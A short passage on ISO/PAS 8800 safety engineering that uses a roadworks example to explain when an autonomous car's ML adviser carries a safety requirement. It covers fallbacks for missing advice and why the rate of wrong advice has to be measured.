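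Under ISO/PAS 8800, the evidence the model needs therefore depends on whether engineers have given it a safety requirement, not on whether they call it an adviser. In the roadworks example they have, since the company's claim holds only if the advice arrives and is usually right. The company could limit the problem by having the car stay out of a closure when advice is missing, and either stop in a safe place or ask remote staff for help. A timer can detect missing advice but not wrong advice that arrives on time, so the company would still have to measure how often the adviser misreads a closure.
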